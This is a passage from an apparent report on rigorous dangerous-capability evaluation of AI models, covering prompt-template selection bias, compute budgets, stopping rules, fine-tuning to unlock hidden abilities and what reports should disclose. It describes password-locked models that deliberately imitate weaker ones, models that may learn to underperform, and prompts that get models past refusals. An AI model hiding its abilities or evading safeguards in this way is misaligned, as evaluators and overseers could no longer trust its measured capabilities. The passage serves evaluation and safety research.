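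In practice the templates share the same 300 questions, so their errors are not independent. An easy sample raises all 61 scores together, so it does not help any one template win. At 50% accuracy, if exactly one of two templates is right on a share *q* of questions, the correlation between their results is 1 − 2*q*, and the inflation is multiplied by √(2*q*). If *q* is 20%, this factor is 0.63 and the inflation is 4.2 points.

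| Templates tried | Best score expected, independent errors | Best score expected, 20% of results differ | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50% |
| 4 | 53.0% | 51.9% | 50% |
| 16 | 55.1% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 61 | 56.7% | 54.2% | 50% |

The best development score keeps rising as an evaluator tries more templates, even though no template is better than any other. An evaluator who plots this score will see what looks like steady progress and may never stop searching. On a held-out set, the scores of the selected templates would stay flat apart from noise.

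Real templates do differ, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. In Hu and Tang's model, if the templates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of *s* and the luck they do not share has a standard deviation of *e*, the genuine share of the winner's lead over the average is

*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

In the example with 300 questions and 20% of results differing, *e* is 1.8 points. If *s* is 2 points, about 55% of the lead is real. With 25 questions, *e* rises to 6.3 points and 9% of the lead is real. In their experiments with 16 questions, the real share of the lead ranged from 1% to 51%.

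### Counting a question as solved if any prompt succeeds

A different error is to run ten prompts and count a question as solved if any of the ten answers is right. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 75% chance of being wrong each time. If its guesses are independent, the chance of at least one right answer is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

A model that can work out 40% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 97%. With a single prompt, it would score 55% and a model that only guesses would score 25%, so this way of counting nearly erases a 30-point difference.

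Random guessing is less of a problem in other formats. When a question requires selecting every true statement out of four, a random guess is right 6% of the time, and ten guesses would include the right answer on 48% of such questions. With ten statements instead of four, ten guesses would include it on only 1%.

Counting a question as solved if any of the model's answers is correct makes sense only if the user can recognize the correct one, as with a software exploit. When the user can't, as with laboratory advice, the evaluator should treat a rule for choosing among the answers, such as taking the most frequent one, as part of the formulation. Under this rule, a random guesser's expected score on four-option questions stays at 25%.

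The same caution applies to older results on rewording. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) wrote ten paraphrases of each request in a small set and had GPT-4 Turbo compare models' replies with its own. Llama-2-70B-chat won 32.2% of the comparisons with the original wordings and 54.9% with the best of the 11 wordings for each request. The average over all wordings was 29.2%. A user would get 54.9% only by sending every request in all 11 wordings and always picking the best reply.

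AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps models to learn whether their answers are right. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, they allowed six models from Anthropic and OpenAI to submit unlimited answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, repeated answers raised scores by 25.2 points when the software reported whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it only confirmed receipt.

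Even the 9.3 points depend on somebody picking out the right answer, because a run counted as successful if any of its answers was correct. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. There was no drop on a software benchmark, where models kept their correct answers. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. An evaluator could include such a model in the formulation, since a user could also use one.

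### How much computation to allow

The thinking budget has no natural upper limit. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models released since November 2025 could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain took twice as many extra tokens as the last.

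A later summary, AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), recommends reporting a curve over budgets instead of one score. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score there is only a lower bound. Raising one recent model's budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of the tasks it could complete with 80% reliability from about 40 minutes of human work to about four hours.

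The benefit of extra computation varies widely between tests. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, raising the usual budget to a far larger one added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam but only 0.3 on HealthBench. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Longer reasoning alone probably adds little on a question about a photograph, because it gives the model nothing new to check. A zoom or measuring tool lets the model look again, which is another reason to test tools and thinking budgets together. The benchmarks covered software, mathematics, medicine, expert knowledge and computer attacks, so nobody has yet measured how performance on visual perception changes with the budget.

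Irregular, the security company that partnered with AISI on the March study, proposes choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the budget grows, this figure starts high because few attempts succeed, then falls, then rises again as the extra tokens go to attempts that will fail anyway. The budget at the lowest point is sensible for an attacker who wants many successes cheaply, but too low for one who needs a single success and can pay more for it, because the success rate may keep rising with a larger budget.

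### When to stop

The decision to stop searching should not depend on gains smaller than the margin of error. If the margin is 5 points and the rule is to stop when gains fall below one point, the decision will depend on noise. Evaluators can instead stop when two successive doublings of the number of formulations have produced no gain larger than the margin of error on new questions.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) describes software that helps evaluators decide how often to repeat each question under one formulation, but not whether an untried formulation would do better. The software stops repeating a task once the estimated success rate is precise enough or no longer changing, which saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs in AISI's tests. It requires more data when the estimated rate is below 1%, since a single rare success may be what evaluators are looking for.

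Random sampling can show that better formulations are probably rare, but not that none exist. Suppose 60 formulations, drawn at random from a large set, all fail to beat the best one found so far. If 5% of the set were better, the chance of missing them all would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that fewer than one in twenty is better. But an attacker needs only one, and the prompts that a team thinks of are not a random sample of those an attacker might try. Glazunov and Brand nearly tripled Gemini 1.5 Flash's score by adding one sentence that their first prompt lacked.

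### What prompts cannot reveal

No number of failed prompts can show that a model lacks an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained text models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a secret password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. An evaluator without the password could try thousands of reasonable prompts and still measure only the weaker model's level of performance.

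The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning the model, or training it a little further, without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, a single good example was often enough to restore most of the performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from than a whole solution. Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on others, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password.

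The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but below their full level, however many examples they received. When good examples are not available, evaluators can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. This usually worked if the evaluators could recognize good answers and the examples used to start the process were not too poor. Both methods could therefore fail on a model whose hidden abilities exceed those of any human demonstrator.

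The MMLU result is a problem for image-based hazard tests because a few hundred spare questions would be as many as the whole VCT contains. The evaluator would need a second set of questions for training or a version of the test with written answers. None of the locked models took images, and the locks were artificial. A model that had learned to underperform without being deliberately locked might be harder or easier to unlock.

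In the password experiments, the researchers knew that the model already had the ability. With an ordinary model, evaluators can check whether fine-tuning taught it the skill by giving the same training to another model that they believe lacks the skill. They should also keep the score from before the training, since the version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained not to refuse scored lower on one test than the normal version.

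Prompt search alone is therefore weak evidence of safety if attackers have the weights and can fine-tune the model, or if the danger comes from the model acting on its own.

### Cost, comparability and secrecy

A search that is cheap with short questions about images becomes expensive with the same number of long tasks. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so 2,900 of them would cost $29,000. For such tasks, evaluators have to screen formulations on few items and with small token budgets, and they may miss those that help only late in a run.

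Searching also makes scores harder to compare. If one developer tries 60 prompts and another uses the benchmark's default, the difference between their scores partly reflects how much each one searched. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found that for embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, most of the scores developers had reported were above the median score from a range of plausible prompts. The paper calls this "prompt hacking" and points out that it need not be deliberate, since a developer may just report the prompt that worked best during development.

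Giving every model the same prompt does not make the comparison neutral either. Cao and colleagues found that wordings that suited one model often did not suit another. Seven models' rankings of the 11 wordings had an agreement score of only 0.24, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Almost no wording was worst for all seven.

The International Network resolves part of the conflict by separating grading from prompting. Graders should apply the same criteria to all models, but the prompts may differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Evaluators can publish two scores for each model, one from a fixed common prompt and one from a prompt search with the same budget for every model. They can compare the first score with older results and should use the second to judge whether a model crosses a danger threshold.

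Publishing the winning prompt lets others check the result, but it can also help an attacker. The risk is low for general advice that is widely known and useful to everyone, such as putting the question after the image or turning on a zoom tool. It is much higher for a prompt that gets a model past its refusals or improves its advice on growing a virus. Publication can also help developers game the test, since they could train a model to do badly on the published prompt without making it any safer. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls for keeping evaluation resources secure so that developers cannot game them.

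Evaluators can publish the procedure, the number of formulations, the size of the gains and the curve, and share the exact wording of dangerous prompts only with the developer and government testers. If they withheld everything, outsiders couldn't judge whether the search was serious.

### What an evaluation report should disclose

- The exact model version, the provider, the dates of the test and the state of the safeguards.
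- The allowed formulations, the search budget and the stopping rule, with the date on which the evaluators fixed them.
- The number of formulations tried, including those discarded, and who or what wrote them.
- The full text of the baseline prompt and the chosen prompt, or the reason for withholding it and the names of the bodies that have seen it.
- The order of image and text, the image size and compression, and any cropping or shrinking.
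- The tools available and how often the model used them.
- The reasoning setting, the token limit and the number of attempts per question.
- The rule for choosing one answer from several, and whether a real user could apply it.
- The division of the questions into development and held-out sets, and any use of the held-out set before the final score.
- The development and held-out scores of the baseline and the chosen formulation, with confidence intervals, and the score without images.
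- The number of refusals and unreadable answers, and how the graders treated them.
- The best held-out score plotted against formulations tried and against computation, and whether either curve was still rising.
- Any fine-tuning, with the number and source of the examples, or a statement that there was none.
- The kind of attacker whose skill, money and access the search was meant to match.
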